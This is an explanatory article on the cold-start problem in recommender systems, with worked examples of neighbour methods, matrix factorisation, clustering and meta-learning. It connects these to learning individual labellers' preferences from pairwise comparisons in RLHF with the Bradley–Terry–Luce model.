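# Cold-start recommendation from similar users, and preference learning for language models

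## What cold start is, for recommenders and for labellers

Cold start is the problem of serving a user about whom a system has little or no data. The term comes from work on recommender systems, which suggest films, songs or products. These systems usually address the problem by using the records of earlier users who seem to have similar tastes. Developers of language models face the same problem when they want a model to suit a particular person whose preferences nobody has recorded.

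When someone creates a Netflix profile, the service asks them to choose a few titles they like and uses the choices to "jump start" its recommendations. Anyone who skips this optional step starts with a set of titles that Netflix describes as diverse and popular. Once the person begins watching, their viewing overrides those first picks, and recent viewing counts for more than old. Netflix bases its recommendations partly on other members with similar tastes. It also considers the person's languages, device and time of day, but not their age or gender.

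A labeller reads a question and two candidate answers from a chatbot and says which answer is better. Before a new labeller makes their first choice, the chatbot's developer cannot tell whether they like short answers or long ones, blunt or diplomatic, but does have a large file of other labellers' choices. Like the film service, the developer has to work out whose earlier choices help predict the newcomer's.

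### Rows, columns and blanks

A recommender system predicts a user's preference for an item, or how likely the user is to interact with it (Zhang, Bei and colleagues, *Cold-Start Recommendation towards the Era of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, 2025). Most such systems use data in the form of a user–item table, with one row per user and one column per item. A cell holds a rating, purchase or viewing if there was one, but most cells are blank. Jannach, Pu and colleagues, in *Recommender systems* (2021), trace the idea of recommendation as filling in the blanks to GroupLens, a news filter from 1994. They consider it still the predominant framing, although the cells now hold records of behaviour more often than ratings, and the order of the items matters more than the exact scores.

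Collaborative filtering predicts one user's preferences from the recorded preferences of many users. *Methods and Metrics for Cold-Start Recommendations* (Schein, Popescul and colleagues, 2002) describes its pure form as using only what the community rated or bought, and no attributes of the users or items. Content-based filtering uses descriptions of the items instead of data from the community. If Ana has rated three heist films highly, a content-based system recommends another heist film. A collaborative system finds other people who liked those three and recommends whatever else they liked, which may be a cookery programme. Many systems, including Netflix's, are hybrids of the two.

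A new item is an empty column in the table, a new user is an empty row, and a newly launched system has a nearly empty table. Content-based filtering works fairly well for new items, because a new film comes with a cast list and a genre. It works much less well for new users, because they have no liked films to match against. Pure collaborative filtering fails in all three cases because it relies entirely on the missing entries.

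### Early systems and the name

The phrase "collaborative filtering" entered the field in 1992 with Tapestry, an experimental mail system. Tapestry's users wrote their own filtering rules, which could draw on other people's opinions, for instance by selecting messages that a particular colleague had endorsed. Two years later, GroupLens automated the choice of whose judgement to follow. Readers of Usenet, a network of online discussion groups, rated articles from 1 to 5, and GroupLens predicted each reader's score for an unread article from the scores of those who had already rated it.

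*Human-centered recommender systems* (Konstan and Terveen, 2021) compares GroupLens with two systems from 1995, the music recommender Ringo and the Bellcore Video Recommender. All three relied on finding neighbours, meaning other users with a history of similar tastes, so they had trouble with people who had no history. GroupLens gave newcomers average predictions. Ringo had them first rate a list of artists (initially 125) on a seven-point scale. Artists whom many people had rated were near the top, which made overlap with other users more likely. Bellcore's researchers emailed each participant a list of 500 videos, 250 of which were the same for everybody. Netflix's sign-up screen still uses both approaches, offering a few questions to those willing to answer and a popular selection to the rest.

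The Bellcore team also asked the same people to rate the same videos again six weeks later. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.83, which the team used to estimate a ceiling on how accurate any prediction could be. Because people rate the same video somewhat differently each time, even predictions based on a complete record would have some error.

The terminology was still unsettled in 2002. Schein and colleagues used "cold start" that year mainly for items that nobody had yet rated, citing in a footnote a 1997 paper that had used the phrase for a company with almost no knowledge of its customers' preferences. They acknowledged that recommending to new users was a cold-start problem too. In the same year, Rashid, Albert and colleagues called it "the new user problem" in *Getting to Know You*, and counted learning about a new user among the field's crucial unsolved questions. Commercial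 sites later moved away from asking new users for a list of ratings. Konstan and Terveen report that these sites generally preferred to start from a generic or stereotyped profile, because a questionnaire might drive customers away.

The Netflix Prize, which ran from 2006 to 2009, offered one million dollars to whoever could improve on Netflix's own rating predictions by at least 10%. According to Wikipedia's *Netflix Prize*, the training data contained about 100 million ratings by 480,189 users of 17,770 films, or roughly 1.2% of the possible user-film pairs. The contest drew hundreds of researchers into the subject, but Konstan and Terveen call it, from the user's point of view, "a disaster out of which great things bloomed", because the teams predicted ratings of films that people had already watched, while a film service needs to know what to show next. The contest is also weak evidence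 about cold start, because the average user in the data had rated more than 200 films, so it mostly measured prediction for people with a long history.

### From film viewers to labellers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way of fitting a language model to human preferences. Labellers see a prompt with two responses and choose the better one. The developer uses many such choices to fit a reward model, a second model that scores responses, and then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. The standard approach uses one reward model for everyone. Suppose that six labellers in ten prefer the shorter of two equally correct answers and the other four prefer the longer. A reward model with no information about who is judging can only learn that short is somewhat better, and training on it pushes the language model towards short answers for all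 ten, however consistently the four prefer long ones. Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation*, call the result of pooling preferences indiscriminately "one-size-fits-none". The opposite approach is to fit a separate reward model to each labeller, but any one person makes too few comparisons for that.

That is the recommender's dilemma again, and Liu and colleagues treat the two as a single problem. Their formal set-up has users, contexts, actions and recorded choices between pairs of actions, and they read it in both ways:

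| In the shared set-up | Recommender system | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person | User | Labeller |
| Situation | Context, such as the time of day or the category on screen | Prompt |
| Option | Item, such as a film or product | Response |
| Record | Interaction log | Comparison dataset |

For recommenders, the researchers write that working from stored data alone "models cold-start recommendation", where the system estimates one user's preferences from the past interactions of similar users. For language models, the same procedure combines several labellers' comparisons to align a model to one of them, called the test labeller. The researchers' algorithm groups users with similar preferences and pools their data. Other researchers build reward models that adapt to the individual.

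The correspondence between definitions shows that the same equations can describe both settings. That is a good reason to try a method from one in the other, but it leaves open whether a method that works on film ratings will work on labellers. For their own test on real data, Liu and colleagues used Reddit TL;DR, a dataset built around summaries of Reddit posts, and no recommendation logs. The two columns also match only approximately in places. A viewer's log usually records what the person watched or how they rated it, and somebody has to turn that into choices between pairs. The viewer who supplies the data also receives the recommendations, whereas a labeller often judges responses on behalf of customers.

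The largest difference is in the items. Thousands of people rate the same film, so two rows of the user–item table often have entries in the same column. A language model writes a fresh response almost every time, so nearly every response is a new item, and two labellers may never judge the same pair. Content-based filtering handles new films by describing them by their features. Responses can be described in the same way, and labellers compared by the features they favour. Liu and colleagues take those features from the inner layers of a pre-trained language model. But features of the text contain no information about who is reading it, so the new-user form of cold start remains even when the new-item form is addressed.

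### No data, and a little data

Researchers use "cold start" to describe newcomers in different situations. Zhang and colleagues' survey sorts these uses into nine tasks. For new users, its main distinction is between strict cold start, where the person appears after training with no interactions, and normal cold start, where the system has fewer than some number *k* of interactions. Plainer names for these are zero-data and few-data cold start. The survey sets no value for *k*, and some researchers instead separate cold-start users by the date of their first comment or at random. If two papers report a gain "for cold-start users", one may therefore have tested people with no ratings and the other people with a dozen.

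Liu and colleagues' version is a few-data problem, although their description could be read as a no-data one. Every user in their set-up, including the test user, has a dataset of comparisons. The algorithm needs this data because it links two users only if the preferences estimated from their own comparisons are close after allowing for error. For a user with no comparisons, the allowance is so wide that, at any sensible setting, the algorithm links them to nobody.

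Any algorithm that relies on similar users has this problem, because measuring similarity means comparing one person's record with another's. If the newcomer's record is blank, all earlier users are equally similar to them, so the group of "similar users" is the whole population, and a prediction from that group is the population average. Without some evidence about each newcomer, a system can only make the same guess for all of them, as GroupLens did.

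A system can also learn about a new user from evidence other than ratings and comparisons. Zhang and colleagues split a user's profile into an interaction history and a set of features from outside sources, and a strict cold-start user lacks only the history. Background facts such as region or occupation can partly make up for that. Schein and colleagues point out that when a system has such facts, the new-user problem mirrors the new-item problem, and the system can use a person's attributes as it would use a new film's cast list. It is less clear how far these facts can be trusted. Rashid and colleagues describe collaborative filtering as resting on the premise that a person's preferences predict their other preferences better than any other attribute does, and Netflix makes recommendations without using age or gender. A chatbot also has the user's text, which a film service mostly lacks.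 A single typed question shows the user's language, their subject and something of their manner before they have chosen between any answers.

A method that ignores individual taste can score as well as one that accounts for it. Schein and colleagues held back 331 of 1,682 films and predicted which of 943 people would rate them. Their model used the films' actors and the casts of films each person had already rated. A cruder method ignored the films and ranked the most active raters first. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.743 and the crude method 0.747. The model did better only when every person had to receive the same number of recommendations, scoring 0.637 while the crude method fell to chance. This test involved new items. The equivalent for new users is a list of the most popular films, which can also do well on average despite being the same for every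 newcomer.

John Riedl, a pioneer of the field, gave an example of how little such a success may be worth. Konstan and Terveen recall his claim that he could build a supermarket recommender with a very high purchase rate from a printed sign reading "buy bananas and bread". Most American shoppers buy both, and almost all of them had decided whether to buy bananas before they saw the sign. But Konstan and Terveen add that, early on, an obvious recommendation may help a person trust that the system understands them.

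## Predicting a new user's ratings from other users' ratings

The neighbour method used by GroupLens, Ringo and the Bellcore recommender is simple enough to work through by hand, and doing so shows how much a system can learn from a new user's first few ratings.

### Finding neighbours

*Trust your neighbors* (Nikolakopoulos, Ning and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the method with four people's ratings of five films on a scale of 1 to 5. The last row below adds an invented new user, Maya, who has rated two of the films.

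| | The Matrix | Titanic | Die Hard | Forrest Gump | Wall-E | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| John | 5 | 1 | – | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Lucy | 1 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 3.6 |
| Eric | 2 | – | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Diane | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 | – | 3.75 |
| Maya (new) | – | – | 4 | 3 | – | 3.5 |

The first step is to centre the ratings by subtracting each person's average. Diane's 3 for Titanic is 0.75 below her average, so it is a low rating for her, whereas a 3 from John, whose average is 2.5, would be mild praise. Maya's centred ratings are +0.5 for Die Hard and −0.5 for Forrest Gump.

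The second step measures how similar two people are. Write d(u, i) for the centred rating that user u gave film i. The correlation between users u and v is

w(u, v) = Σ d(u, i) d(v, i) / √( Σ d(u, i)² × Σ d(v, i)² )

where each sum runs over the films that both people have rated. It ranges from −1 (opposite tastes) to 1 (the same tastes). An alternative is the cosine, which applies much the same formula to the raw ratings and counts blanks as zero. On the raw ratings, Maya's cosine with Diane is 0.76 and with Eric 0.73, although Diane shares her preference for Die Hard over Forrest Gump and Eric has the opposite one. Raw ratings are all positive, so the cosine mostly registers that Eric rated the same films. Centring removes this problem.

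John has the highest correlation with Maya, 1.00, but Forrest Gump is the only film they have both rated. Any pair with a single shared film gets a correlation of 1 or −1, unless one of the centred ratings is zero. The third step therefore shrinks similarities based on few shared films. A common rule multiplies each similarity by n / (n + β), where n is the number of shared films and β is a constant the developer tunes. With β = 2, a similarity based on one shared film shrinks to a third of its value, and one based on two films shrinks to half.

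| Earlier user | Films shared with Maya | Correlation | After shrinking | After shrinking, if Maya gives Die Hard 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diane | 2 | 0.97 | 0.49 | −0.49 |
| John | 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| Eric | 2 | −0.89 | −0.45 | 0.45 |
| Lucy | 2 | −1.00 | −0.50 | 0.50 |

The last step predicts Maya's rating of a film as her own average plus a weighted average of her neighbours' centred ratings:

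prediction(u, i) = average(u) + Σ w(u, v) d(v, i) / Σ |w(u, v)|

The sums run over the chosen neighbours who have rated film i. With Diane and John as the neighbours, the prediction for The Matrix is 3.5 + (0.49 × 0.25 + 0.33 × 2.5) / (0.49 + 0.33), or about 4.7. The prediction for Titanic is about 2.4. Only John has rated Wall-E, so he is the only neighbour who contributes to its prediction of 3.0. The system recommends The Matrix because it has the highest predicted rating.

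If Maya had given Die Hard a 2 instead of a 4, her average would drop to 2.5, every similarity would change sign, and Lucy and Eric would replace Diane and John as her neighbours. Her predicted rating for The Matrix would fall to 0.4, below the bottom of the scale, and Titanic would rise to 3.9 and become the recommendation. Raising Die Hard from 4 to 5 would not have changed her similarities. When someone has rated two films, one rating is always as far above their average as the other is below it, so the correlations depend only on which film they preferred. If they gave both films the same rating, the formula divides zero by zero.

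Zhao and Wang (2016), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Two-Stage Recommendation for Cold-Start Collaborative Filtering*, derive a version of the weighted average from a statistical model. They assume that all users' ratings of an item jointly follow a normal distribution, with some users correlated and others not. Standard formulas then give the best prediction of the unknown ratings from the known ones. If everyone's ratings vary by the same amount and the people who have already rated the item are uncorrelated with one another, the prediction reduces to the sum of centred ratings weighted by correlation. The second condition rarely holds among neighbours, since people who resemble Maya tend to resemble each other. As a result, the weighted average counts two neighbours with nearly identical tastes as two separate opinions, when they should count as little more than one.

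In *Empirical Analysis of Predictive Algorithms for Collaborative Filtering* (1998, posted online in 2013), Breese, Heckerman and Kadie tested predictions on records from real users. They hid all but two entries in each test user's record and used those two to rank the remaining items. They scored each ranking as a percentage of the best achievable score and compared it with a list of the most popular items. On film ratings, the correlation method scored 41.6 and the popularity list 30.8. The scores were 39.4 and 20.2 on television viewing, and 60.6 and 49.1 on visits to parts of Microsoft's website.

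Two entries were clearly useful, but the researchers got these results with a modified correlation method. One change, called default voting, fills in a neutral or slightly negative rating where only one of two people has rated an item, so that the comparison covers more than the items both have rated. Another gives less weight to items that nearly everyone has rated, because agreement on them is weak evidence of a person's taste.

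When predicting exact film ratings on a scale of 0 to 5 from two known ratings, correlation without default voting was off by an average of 1.26 points. A model that sorted people into a few broad types, which takes less data than finding each person's individual neighbours, was off by 1.13. With ten known ratings, correlation was more accurate, with an average error of 1.07 points compared with 1.14 for the other model.

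### From similar people to similar films

Item-to-item filtering compares columns of the table instead of rows. Two films are similar if the same people tend to rate them both high or both low. The system predicts a person's rating of a film from that person's own ratings of similar films:

prediction(u, i) = average(i) + Σ w(i, j) (rating(u, j) − average(j)) / Σ |w(i, j)|

Here average(i) is film i's average rating, w(i, j) is the correlation between films i and j, and the sums run over films j that the user has rated.

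In the example, The Matrix and Die Hard have a correlation of 0.88. If Maya had rated only Die Hard, giving it a 4, her rating would be 0.67 above that film's average of 3.33. Her predicted rating for The Matrix would then be that film's average of 3 plus 0.67, or 3.67. The user-based method cannot use a single rating, because it subtracts the user's average from each rating, and with only one rating the result is zero.

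Item-to-item filtering needs fewer ratings from a new user because the similarities between items come from everyone else's ratings. The system can compute these similarities before Maya arrives, then use her ratings only to select the relevant ones. Most commercial services also have far more users than items, which makes similarities between items more reliable than those between users. Nikolakopoulos and colleagues give the example of a system with 1,000 users, 100 items and 10,000 evenly spread ratings. An average user has about 650 possible neighbours but shares only one rated item with a typical other user, while a typical pair of items has ten raters in common. The researchers consider a few trustworthy neighbours far preferable to many doubtful ones.

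User-based filtering has the advantage when items outnumber users, as in a recommender for research papers. Item-to-item filtering also loses its advantage when nearly every item is new, as with a chatbot's responses. It also tends to recommend items similar to those the user has already chosen. A user-based system could recommend a western to someone who has watched only comedies if a viewer with similar ratings loved it.

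### Describing a person with a few weights

Matrix factorisation, which became widely known during the Netflix Prize, replaces direct comparisons with a small set of shared factors. Each film i gets a short list of numbers, q_i, and each user u gets a list of the same length, θ_u, which holds the weights that the user puts on the factors. The predicted rating is

μ + b_i + θ_u·q_i

where μ is the average of all ratings, b_i is how far film i's average lies above or below it, and the last term multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. (Many versions include another term for how generously the user rates.) Nobody tells the system what the factors mean. It chooses all the numbers together so that the predictions fit the known ratings, and a factor may turn out to resemble "action" or "sentimental".

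A new user has no θ_u, and refitting the whole model for every arrival would be slow. Biswas, Lakshmanan and Basu Ray (2017), in *Combating the Cold Start User Problem in Model Based Collaborative Filtering*, make use of the fact that a handful of ratings from one person hardly changes what the system knows about the films. The system can hold the q_i fixed and solve only for the newcomer's weights. Let y_i be the newcomer's rating of film i minus that film's average, μ + b_i. The task is to choose the θ that minimises

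Σ (y_i − θ·q_i)² + λ‖θ‖²

where the sum runs over the films the newcomer has rated. The first term measures how badly θ fits those ratings, and the second penalises large weights. This is a ridge regression. Setting the derivative with respect to θ to zero gives (Σ q_i q_iᵀ + λI) θ = Σ y_i q_i, where I is the identity matrix, and so

θ = (Σ q_i q_iᵀ + λI)⁻¹ Σ y_i q_i

Biswas and colleagues assume that users' weights follow a normal distribution centred on zero. In the simplest case, the penalty's strength, λ, is the variance of the noise in ratings divided by the variance of the weights between users. The penalty is therefore heavier when ratings are noisier and lighter when users' tastes differ more.

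This example uses a single made-up factor, with a value of +1 for The Matrix and Die Hard and −1 for the other three films. Maya rated Die Hard 0.67 above its average and Forrest Gump 0.75 below. With λ = 1, her weight is (0.67 + 0.75) / (2 + 1), or 0.47. Her predicted rating for The Matrix rises from the film's average of 3 to 3.47, and the one for Wall-E falls from 3.67 to 3.19. These adjustments are smaller than the neighbour method's because the penalty limits how far two ratings can move the estimate.

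If Maya had rated nothing, both sums would be empty and the equation would become λθ = 0. Then θ would be 0, and each film's predicted rating would be its average. Because θ = 0 represents the average user, a newcomer without ratings gets the average user's recommendations, with Forrest Gump first and Wall-E second. When the table records viewings instead of ratings, the same calculation ranks films by how many people watched them. This is the popularity baseline, and any method for new users has to beat it to show that it has learned something about the individual.

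Real systems use many more factors than most newcomers have ratings. With 128 factors and two ratings, infinitely many sets of weights would fit perfectly. The penalty yields a single set, which is a combination of the two rated films' factors, and leaves the user at the average in every other direction. The predictions therefore depend heavily on which films the newcomer rates, so developers can choose which films to ask about.

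Developers still use this kind of update. *Ultra Fast Warm Start Solution for Graph Recommendations* (2025) describes a similar method called folding-in, which recalculates one user's factors from their latest interactions without retraining the rest of the model. The computation required grows in proportion to the number of items times the number of factors. For a user with no interactions, folding-in also returns zero.

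### Assigning new users to clusters

The music service Deezer combines factors of this kind with information it has about people on the day they register. Briand, Salha-Galvan and colleagues describe the system, which went live in 2020, in *A Semi-Personalized System for User Cold Start Recommendation on Music Streaming Apps* (2021). Deezer first computes factors for its established users and sorts these users into 1,000 clusters. It then trains a neural network on them to predict a person's factors from their age, country and activity, such as songs played, skipped or liked. For a new user, the network predicts these factors from whatever data is available from their first day, including any favourite artists picked at sign-up. Deezer then finds the cluster nearest to the predicted factors and recommends the tracks most popular within it.

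To test this, the researchers took 70,000 established users and 30,000 people who had registered in the first week of November 2020. They recommended 50 tracks, out of 50,000, to each of 10,000 of the new users and counted how many the person played in the next 30 days. They ran the test with two sets of factors, one based mainly on which tracks appear together in playlists and similar collections, and one based on which users played which tracks.

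| Recommendation | Share played, playlist-based factors | Share played, listening-based factors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most popular tracks on Deezer | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| Tracks closest to the average of first-day plays | 9.3% | 16.9% |
| Tracks closest to the network's prediction | 9.6% | 18.5% |
| Most popular tracks in the predicted cluster | 22.8% | 19.0% |

The cluster method did best, scoring about two and a half times as high as the popularity baseline. With playlist-based factors, it did more than twice as well as recommending the tracks closest to each person's own predicted taste, but with listening-based factors it had almost no advantage over these individual recommendations. Clustering seems to help most when a predicted taste is roughly right but too noisy to pick out particular songs. Clustering people directly on their registration data, without the network, scored 8.8%, no better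 than the popularity baseline.

About 5% of the newcomers did nothing on their first day, so Deezer knew only their age and country. The cluster method still scored 17.7% for them. The popularity baseline scored 8.9%, but across all newcomers, so the comparison is rough. It suggests that age and country can help considerably in predicting musical taste. A listener's country may matter more for songs than for films, since the paper's clusters include Brazilian listeners to sertanejo, a kind of country music, and German listeners to schlager.

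The test may somewhat overstate how well the system works, because it included only newcomers who played at least 50 tracks in their first month. This leaves out people who gave up quickly, possibly because of poor recommendations. Deezer also ran a month-long experiment on its live service, in which more new users played a recommended playlist or saved it as a favourite with the cluster system than with Deezer's previous system. The differences were statistically significant, but Deezer published only relative results and no numbers of users.

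### Learning where to start

Ridge regression starts each new user's estimate at the average and adjusts it as ratings arrive. Meta-learning uses earlier users' data to find a starting point from which a few ratings will improve the model's predictions for a new user. *MeLU* (Lee, Im and colleagues, 2019) applies this approach with a neural network that predicts ratings from facts about the person, such as age and occupation, and about the film, such as genre and director.

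For each existing user, the training procedure sets ten ratings aside. It makes a copy of part of the network's weights, W, and adjusts the copy to the user's other ratings with one or more gradient steps:

W′ = W − α∇L(W)

L is the prediction error on those other ratings, ∇L(W) is the direction in which the error grows fastest, and α sets the size of the step. The procedure then tests the adjusted network on the ten ratings it set aside and changes the shared starting weights W to reduce the error on those ten. After many rounds, W may not suit any user perfectly, but it adapts quickly. For a new user, the system takes the same small step using their ratings. If they have no ratings, it predicts from W and their attributes.

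Lee and colleagues tested MeLU on MovieLens, a dataset with a million film ratings, treating a fifth of the users as new. On a scale of 1 to 5, MeLU's predictions for these users were off by an average of 0.79, compared with about 1.07 for two other models. One gradient step achieved nearly all of this gain, and five steps lowered the error only from 0.788 to 0.785. The advantage was smaller on a dataset of book ratings, which run from 1 to 10. MeLU's average error there was 1.87, compared with 2.05 for the better of the other two models.

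The researchers left out collaborative filtering, the obvious method to compare against, on the grounds that it cannot make predictions for new users. But every new user in the test came with between three and ninety ratings, which matrix factorisation with a ridge step could also have used. The experiment therefore shows that adapting to a person's ratings helps, but not whether a learned starting point is the best way to do it.

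Later researchers tried to improve on using one starting point for everybody. According to *Deep Meta-learning in Recommendation Systems* (2022), MPML keeps several starting points and gives each new user the one that works best after adapting to their ratings. MAMO adjusts the starting point to the user's profile, and PAML adjusts it to their preferences using social connections. *Diverse Preference Augmentation with Multiple Domains for Cold-start Recommendations* (2022) reports poor results for MeLU on a sparse dataset of CDs, possibly because the model had overfitted to the few interactions available. Another method, which added likely interactions from neighbours to each person's record, did much better. On Deezer's data, with playlist-based factors, MeLU scored 15.0% with individual recommendations and 19.7% when the researchers combined it with clusters.

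In *Is Meta-Learning the Right Approach for the Cold-Start Problem in Recommender Systems?*, Buffelli, Strzalka and colleagues (2023) raised a more basic challenge. They point out that comparing a meta-learned model directly with an ordinary one is unfair, because only the meta-learned model sees a new user's ratings at test time. They gave ordinary models the same ratings as additional inputs, tuned the models carefully, and concluded that the two kinds of model perform about equally well.

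Their results for new users rating familiar items are more favourable to meta-learning than that conclusion suggests. A meta-learned model had the top score on three of the four datasets, and DropoutNet, an ordinary model, had the top score on the fourth. But no single meta-learned model was reliably the best. MAMO came first on two datasets and last on another.

Buffelli and colleagues also object that a meta-learned system must either adapt its network every time a user needs a recommendation or store separate weights for each user. With billions of users, this is slow and takes a lot of computing resources. The ridge step produces only a short list of weights per user.

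Researchers have since applied the method to language models. *Meta-Learning for Cold-Start Personalization in Prompt-Tuned LLMs* (2025) leaves the language model unchanged and learns a starting point for a soft prompt, a set of adjustable numbers placed before the user's text. The soft prompt then adapts using between one and five of the user's interactions. *Cold-Starts in Generative Recommendation* (2026) describes systems that skip this training. They give a language model the new user's profile or short history and ask it for recommendations directly, relying on what it learned from text in general.

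### Where ratings let these methods down

All of these methods depend on overlapping ratings. Neighbour methods need overlap between the newcomer and earlier users. Item-to-item filtering and matrix factorisation need it among earlier users, so they work better for a newcomer with few ratings, but they also fail when the whole table is sparse. Shrinkage reduces the weight of a chance match relative to better-supported neighbours, but it doesn't help when there is only one neighbour. Maya's prediction for Wall-E rests on John alone, so it is 3.0 with or without shrinkage. Default voting compares users on more items, but only by filling gaps with assumed ratings.

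Ratings are also not missing at random. Breese and colleagues note that people mostly rate things they have chosen to watch or read, and they tend to choose things they expect to like. If only horror fans watch a horror film, its average rating may be 4.5, and a system with no data about Maya will predict 4.5 for her too. More ratings from the same fans will not correct this. Briand and colleagues warn that DropoutNet may give biased predictions because it assumes data are missing at random.

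The same selection makes it hard to interpret a person's average. Nikolakopoulos and colleagues give the example of a customer who has given top marks to everything they bought. Centring treats this person as easy to please, but they may be very hard to please and careful about what they buy.

People also use the scale differently, and centring only partly corrects for this. Two people can both average 3 when one alternates between 1 and 5 and the other almost always gives 3, so a 5 from the second person is stronger praise. Dividing each centred rating by the spread of that person's ratings corrects for this, but estimating an average and a spread takes a fair number of ratings. Maya's average of 3.5 comes from only two films. If she happened to rate two favourites first, that average would be higher than her usual rating, and the system would overestimate her ratings of other films.

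Comparisons avoid this problem. If Maya prefers Die Hard to Forrest Gump, it does not matter whether she would have rated them 5 and 4 or 3 and 1, so the system does not have to estimate her personal scale. Nikolakopoulos and colleagues mention predicting relative preferences as an alternative when adjusting the ratings is impossible or does not help. For a newcomer with two ratings, this loses little information, because the neighbour method already used only the order of the two films. However, a comparison cannot show whether Maya loved both films or disliked both, and a single answer does not show how strong her preference is. The Bradley–Terry–Luce model, which is standard in preference learning for language models, recovers some of that strength from how consistently people choose one option over another.

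## Learning preferences from pairwise comparisons

Chatbot developers usually ask labellers to compare answers instead of scoring them. One reason, according to Liu and colleagues, is that people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to put a number on each. Comparisons also avoid the problem that people use rating scales differently. Lu and Negahban note in *Individualized Rank Aggregation using Nuclear Norm Regularization* (2014) that old ratings remain usable, because someone who has rated p items has also ordered up to p(p − 1)/2 pairs. Twenty ratings yield 190 comparisons, minus any ties.

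A recommender can also collect comparisons without asking for them. *Preference Completion* (Park et al., 2015) treats a choice from a menu as a preference for the chosen item over every other item on it. If Maya opens one of ten titles on her screen, the service gains nine comparisons, assuming she looked at all ten.

### From rewards to choices

The Bradley–Terry–Luce (BTL) model takes its name from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952, and Duncan Luce, who developed a theory of individual choice later that decade. In the version that most researchers use for language models, a feature map φ(x, a) turns a prompt x and an answer a into a list of numbers. User u has a preference vector θ_u, which holds the weight they put on each number, and their reward for the answer is θ_u·φ(x, a). The probability that they prefer answer a to answer b is

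P(a preferred to b) = σ(θ_u·z), where z = φ(x, a) − φ(x, b)

and σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function. If the two rewards are equal, the probability is one half. As the gap between them grows, it approaches 0 or 1.

Suppose φ has only two features, length (0 for short, 1 for long) and formality (0 for casual, 1 for formal). A hypothetical labeller, Omar, has θ = (−1, 0.5), so he dislikes length and mildly likes formality.

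| Answer a | Answer b | z | θ·z | Probability that Omar prefers a |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short, casual | Long, casual | (−1, 0) | 1 | 73% |
| Short, formal | Short, casual | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 62% |
| Short, formal | Long, casual | (−1, 1) | 1.5 | 82% |
| Long, formal | Short, casual | (1, 1) | −0.5 | 38% |

If both weights were twice as large, Omar would rank the four kinds of answer in the same order, but he would pick the short answer in the top row 88% of the time instead of 73%. A set of yes-or-no choices can therefore show how strong a preference is. However, the model can't separate a strong preference from a weaker one that he applies more consistently.

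### Estimating the weights

The developer sees Omar's choices and has to work back to θ. For each choice i, let z_i be the features of the answer he chose minus those of the answer he rejected. If his choices are independent, the probability of the whole record is the product of the σ(θ·z_i). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and subtracting a penalty on large weights gives the regularised log-likelihood:

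Σ log σ(θ·z_i) − (λ/2)‖θ‖²

The estimate is the θ that maximises this. The derivative of log σ(t) is 1 − σ(t), so at the maximum

λθ = Σ (1 − σ(θ·z_i)) z_i

Each choice pulls θ towards the features of the chosen answer with strength 1 − σ(θ·z_i), the probability that the current estimate gave to the opposite choice. Surprising choices therefore count for more. Unlike in ridge regression, the equation has no closed-form solution, but a computer can find the single maximum quickly. The penalty is essential with so little data. If Omar has chosen the short answer every time, the unpenalised likelihood keeps rising as the length weight decreases towards minus infinity.

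With λ = 1, the estimate starts at zero and changes as follows. The last column gives the estimated probability that Omar prefers a short, formal answer to a long, casual one. The true probability is 82%.

| Omar's choice | Estimated θ (length, formality) | Predicted probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | (0, 0) | 50% |
| Short, casual over long, casual | (−0.40, 0) | 60% |
| Short, formal over long, formal | (−0.67, 0) | 66% |
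| Short, formal over short, casual | (−0.67, 0.40) | 75% |

The second choice moved the length weight less than the first did, because the model already gave that choice a higher probability. Neither choice moved the formality weight, since the answers in each pair were equally formal, and it would stay at zero however many more equally formal pairs were compared.

### What the comparisons cover

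The information matrix keeps track of which preferences the data have tested:

M = λI + Σ z_i z_iᵀ

After Omar's first two choices, M has rows (3, 0) and (0, 1). The two comparisons of length add 1 each to the penalty of 1, which gives the 3, and the 1 in the second row is the penalty alone. His third choice raises that 1 to 2. The smallest eigenvalue of M measures how well the data cover the least-tested direction. Here it is the smaller diagonal entry.

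That direction can combine several features. If every long answer in the dataset is also formal and every short one casual, each z is (1, 1) or (−1, −1). After n comparisons the eigenvalues are λ + 2n and λ. The data then show whether Omar prefers long, formal answers to short, casual ones, but not how he feels about length and formality separately.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bound the error of the maximum-likelihood estimate in terms of such a matrix. They use the average of the products, Σ_D = (1/n) Σ z_i z_iᵀ, and measure an error e by ‖e‖_A = √(eᵀAe), with A = Σ_D + λI. With probability at least 1 − δ,

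‖θ̂ − θ*‖_A ≤ C √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² )

Here θ̂ is the estimate, θ* the true vector, d the number of features, n the number of comparisons, B a limit on the length of θ, and C a constant. The bound shrinks as comparisons accumulate, but apart from the λ term, the norm on the left counts an error in a feature only to the extent that the compared pairs differed in that feature. In a dataset of pairs that differ only in length, the squared norm is (1 + λ) times the squared length error plus λ times the squared formality error. The developer can make λ as small as they like, so an estimate can be badly wrong about formality and still satisfy the bound.

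To bound the ordinary distance between θ̂ and θ*, Liu and colleagues have to divide by the square root of the smallest eigenvalue of M. Apart from its effect on M, the number of comparisons appears in their bound only inside a logarithm, where a larger number makes the bound slightly worse. A thousand length-only comparisons don't raise the smallest eigenvalue, so they don't improve the bound.

*On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons* (Chen and Tan, 2024) proves that if the difference between two options is not a combination of differences that labellers have compared, no algorithm can reliably learn which option is better, even from unlimited data. For example, two labellers who agree about length but hold opposite views on formality would produce identical records on pairs that differ only in length. This limit matters only when the available options differ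 in a way the comparisons did not test. If a chatbot always writes formally, Omar's view of formality does not affect which response it should give him.

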